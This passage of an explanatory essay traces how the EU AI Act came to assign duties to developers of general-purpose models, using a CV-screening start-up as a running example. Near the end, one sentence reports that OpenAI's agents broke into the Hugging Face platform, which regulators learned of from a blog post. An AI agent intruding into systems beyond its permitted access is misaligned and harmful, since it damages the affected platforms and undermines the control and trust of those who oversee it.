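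Results also varied with how a developer released its model. EleutherAI, which publishes its models openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing. Google, which offered PaLM 2 only through its own services, scored 11 out of 12 on deployment. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a company selling access may treat its training data as a trade secret or a legal liability, while a developer that gives its model away has little control over how people use it.

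These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would have scored badly, even though some of the duties in Article 28b, such as documentation for downstream providers, didn't require publication. The authors left out a few of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside, and they warn that the scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be. The scores describe only June 2023, when none of these duties was law, and the authors have since added a note that company practices have changed considerably.

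The researchers nevertheless thought that companies could comply. They took the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got 42 out of 48, so between them the two developers already largely met the 12 requirements. OpenAI would have found it easier to reach that total than Hugging Face would. It could publish more about its data and computing whenever it chose, although in its GPT-4 report it cited competition and safety as reasons not to. Hugging Face could not monitor how people used copies of BLOOM they had already downloaded.

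## Whether developers of the underlying models should carry legal duties

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether developers could meet the duties in Article 28b. Governments and companies were already divided in 2022 over whether the law should impose such duties at all.

Take a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants. It has no model of its own, so it sends each CV through an API to a large company's model, with instructions to score the applicant out of ten, and shows employers the scores. Suppose women get lower scores than men with the same experience. The start-up chose to use the model for hiring, but the large company chose the data the model learned from.

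### The case for duties on the developer

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that the large company developing the underlying model must be held responsible for its part. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, the research organisation where two of the writers worked. Sarah Myers West, one of the two, told Hendrix (2023) in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* that discussions about the brief had started before ChatGPT came out.

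Models can repeat the prejudices in their training data, and some have reproduced people's phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Gebru and colleagues argue that such harms will carry over into whatever companies build on a model, however they adapt it, and that developers can address them only in the model itself.

The argument for giving developers legal duties requires only that they can fix some faults once, and better, at the source, not that they alone can fix them. The start-up could itself delete names and photographs from the CVs, or send in pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and correct for any gap in the scores. But a CV reveals a person's sex in many other ways, such as a women's college or a year of maternity leave, and every other company with a hiring tool built on that model would have to do the same work.

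The brief also claims that downstream companies usually can't inspect a model's training data or find the gaps in its testing. This is true of the start-up, which sees only the CV it submits and the score it gets back. It can measure the gap between men's and women's scores but can't trace the cause. A company that downloads an open model is better placed because it can retrain the model, though it may still know little about the original data. If rules cover only the final product, the start-up can blame a model it can't inspect, and the developer can blame the start-up's choice of use. West told Hendrix that such rules could give everyone involved a kind of plausible deniability.

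Gebru and colleagues conclude that the company that controls a model's data and design, often the richer one, should be responsible for them, while a start-up should answer for how it applies the model. They therefore opposed the Council's exemption for developers whose instructions rule out high-risk uses, because it would let a sentence in the terms of use shift liability to the company least able to find the fault. They compare such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely tell people much about what happens to their data.

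Gebru and colleagues also conceded that no stable standard existed for evaluating general-purpose models and that researchers had agreed on very few tests for language models. They took this as a reason to keep narrow benchmarks out of the law. It also means that a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer had tested its model badly, so a duty to document and disclose would be easier to enforce than a duty to make the model good.

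### The case against

On 27 September 2022, ten trade associations led by BSA (2022), which represents software companies, urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the use of AI in Europe.

Opponents' best argument is about risk, because the Act treats particular uses as dangerous, not the technology itself. The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unsigned document sent to European officials, adds a practical difficulty. The high-risk rules require a provider to keep finding and reducing the risks of its product, but a developer may have "limited visibility" of what customers do with its model. The U.S. government therefore thought full risk management would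 be burdensome for all such developers and impossible for some.

This is right but incomplete. A developer that has never heard of the start-up can't check whether recruiters ever overrule its scores. But the U.S. government also wanted to delete any provision that would make developers disclose trade secrets or confidential business information to other providers, or at least to have developers paid for disclosing it. If the developer can't see how the model is used and the start-up can't inspect the model, one has to give the other information, and much of what the start-up needs is information a developer would call confidential.

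Open-source developers worried instead about who could comply. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* accepts that a company with a large compliance department might manage the proposed duties, but argues that the independent researchers who share and improve thousands of open models could not. Stability AI released open models itself, so it had an interest in lighter rules. Still, a volunteer who uploads a model has no staff to run a quality management system and no customers to pay for one. A paper on EleutherAI's website called on lawmakers to keep Article 28b but make it proportionate and treat open-source development separately.

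The objection that developers cannot know how their models will be used is much stronger against the Council's text than against Parliament's. The Council's Article 4b applied requirements written for products with a specific purpose to systems that have none. Parliament's Article 28b mostly concerned things a developer knows regardless of how customers use the model, such as what data it was trained on.

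The duty to reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks is the exception, since nobody can foresee every use. But a developer could at least begin with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring. Article 28b did not deal well with the volunteer's case, because it applied to foundation models of every size.

### The lobbying

Schyns (2023) traced these arguments in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, using documents obtained under freedom of information laws. She wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft told the Council's Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on them. Schyns dates the US paper to September 2022, but Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* dates it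 to October, which is more likely because the paper comments on revisions made in September.

BSA presented its statement as protecting small companies as well as large ones. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that big technology companies had asked some of his members to sign it. The alliance advised them not to, because exempting developers would put the work of compliance on smaller firms. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors included Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign. It said that the sponsors had no vote and that many European start-ups would fall under the rules too. Both groups could be right about their own members, since a start-up that trains models would want developers to have fewer duties than one that screens CVs would.

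MEPs were just as divided. In their 2022 amendments, the Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group, to which Tudorache belonged, wanted the original developer to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted to add requirements on risk management, data governance and transparency. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) proposed that general-purpose systems should not, by themselves, fall under the Act.

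By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. These figures are incomplete because most MEPs didn't have to report their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts another 67 meetings in March 2023 and attributes Parliament's move away from high-risk rules for all general-purpose AI to the lobbying.

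That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The co-rapporteurs presented their proposal in March, so the proposal may have caused the meetings. Parliament had also never agreed to classify all such systems as high-risk. The Greens and the Left had asked for this, but they were a minority.

The documents from later in 2023 are more revealing because they contain requests. In September, Microsoft, which had said a year earlier that no rules were needed, welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" but asked lawmakers to remove the references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording beside that of the three institutions. Google later compared rules for advanced models to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. The comparison is odd because negotiators were considering outside tests of those models, and carmakers run crash tests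 before they know where people will drive the cars.

### The MEPs' letter of 17 April

While drafting Article 28b, the MEPs in charge of the Act also made a public appeal, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. Its twelve signatories were Benifei and Tudorache, eight shadow rapporteurs from five political groups, and two MEPs who had led other committees' opinions on the bill.

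The letter responded to one from the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month moratorium on developing powerful AI. The MEPs shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not support the moratorium. They asked AI laboratories to do more to make their models safe, to be more open with regulators and to keep control of their systems. The MEPs also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit to agree on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI. They asked democratic countries to consider how to oversee it, and all others, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint.

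None of this was binding. It matters more that the MEPs said they were "determined" to write rules for foundation models into the Act. They had largely written those rules already, since the leaked draft of Article 28b is dated three days earlier. The signatures are still evidence of how far opinion had moved, because both ECR shadow rapporteurs signed even though their group had proposed in 2022 to leave such systems out.

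### Article 28 and the start-up's contract

Parliament also wrote rules for dealings between the two companies. Under Article 28 of the April draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
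- It substantially modifies an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must give the new provider the technical documentation and any other information, technical access or help that the new provider needs to comply and can reasonably expect, but it need not disclose its trade secrets.

The start-up hardly needs this rule to count as a provider, because it sells a new product under its own name for a declared purpose. Another paragraph would help it more, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component, including a foundation model, to agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will give. The Commission would publish optional template terms for these agreements.

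A start-up with four employees can't bargain with a company like OpenAI as an equal, so Article 28a would cancel unfair terms that a company imposed on a small firm. Examples include terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation meets the contract. A supplier also could not use the contract to pass on its fines under the Act.

One weakness of the protection was that a term counted as imposed only if the small firm had tried and failed to negotiate it. Customers often buy API access by clicking to accept standard terms, without trying to negotiate. The supplier had the burden of proof, but a careful start-up would still have asked for changes in writing, even if it expected the supplier to refuse.

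### Who owes what for the CV tool

The start-up's duties are much the same in all four versions of the law, but the developer's change a great deal. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the start-up must manage risks, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and assess its product's conformity before selling it.

| Text | What the developer owes | What the start-up can expect from it |
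|---|---|---|
| **Commission, 2021** | Nothing for the model alone | What its contract provides |
| **Council, December 2022** | Adapted high-risk requirements, unless it excludes all high-risk uses in good faith and has no reason to expect misuse | Information needed to comply, unless the developer is exempt |
| **Parliament, June 2023** | The duties in Article 28b, whatever the use | Documentation, a written agreement and protection from unfair terms |
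| **Final Act, 2024** | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, plus risk duties for the most capable models | Information about the model's capabilities and limits, and a written agreement |

Under the Commission's text, as Mozilla (2022) pointed out, a company that adapts a general-purpose system to a specific purpose takes on all the main obligations. If the start-up asked why women scored lower, the developer could decline to answer. Under the Council's text, the developer could write "not for recruitment" in its instructions and probably owe nothing, unless it had reason to think customers were ignoring those instructions. Under Parliament's text, the developer would have had to examine its training data for bias, and take steps against any it found, before the start-up asked.

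The final Act falls between these. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses a similar example, a firm that plugs a model into hiring software. The developer must give that firm the information listed in Annex XII of the Act, which the firm uses for its own risk assessment. The employer has duties too, including human oversight and keeping the system's logs for at least six months. Teichmann also reads a duty of data governance into Article 53, which covers all model developers, but the article requires documentation rather than unbiased data. So the start-up should learn more about the model than under the Commission's text, but it has no general right to a better model. The final Act also drops Article 28a's protection from unfair terms.

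### What became of Article 28b

The duties on model developers were nearly removed during the trilogue. France hoped that its new company Mistral AI would compete with American companies, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models at a meeting in November 2023, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

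On 28 November, the Council of the EU circulated a compromise that replaced Articles 4b and 28b with rules for "general-purpose AI models". Every developer would have to evaluate and document its model, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU, would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Under the compromise, a model would be presumed capable enough to fall into this second group if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The final Act sets the threshold at 10^25, a tenth as many.

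Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) described the December deal as combining the Council's terminology with Parliament's approach, because the binding duties stayed in the law itself. But Parliament lost much of the content of those duties. The requirements for interpretability and corrigibility were dropped, and the duty to reduce risks no longer covered ordinary models. Parliament did gain something on training data, since the summary now had to describe all the content, not just copyrighted works.

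The systemic-risk tier partly answers the open-source objection. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that open-source developers are exempt from some of the model duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The tier helps the start-up much less, because a model that can score women unfairly may be far below the threshold, where the extra duties don't apply.

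The duties on model developers have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The fight over the code's wording resembled the one over Article 28b. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. Kroet also reported that the US government had written to object to it.

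In March 2025, Benifei, six other signatories of the April 2023 letter, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. A draft of the code had made it voluntary for developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and said they had never intended it. They argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with what its developer must then do. In their view, a model's capabilities help decide whether it falls into the top tier, but the developer of any model in that tier must deal with all its systemic risks, including discrimination and election manipulation.

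*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a later legal paper, identifies omissions and misstatements in the code that could leave a company in breach of the law even if it relies on the code. It also identifies possible loopholes in the law for open-source models and for companies that retrain someone else's model.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Bertuzzi covered the change for his new employer. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as becoming the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement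 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

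The AI Office has also opened a channel for downstream companies whose model supplier falls short on its duties, such as documentation. The start-up could use it today, although its own high-risk duties don't begin until 2 December 2027. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) attributes that date to a later amendment of the Act. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the start-up would have had all the duties and the developer none, but for the next year the developer has most of them.
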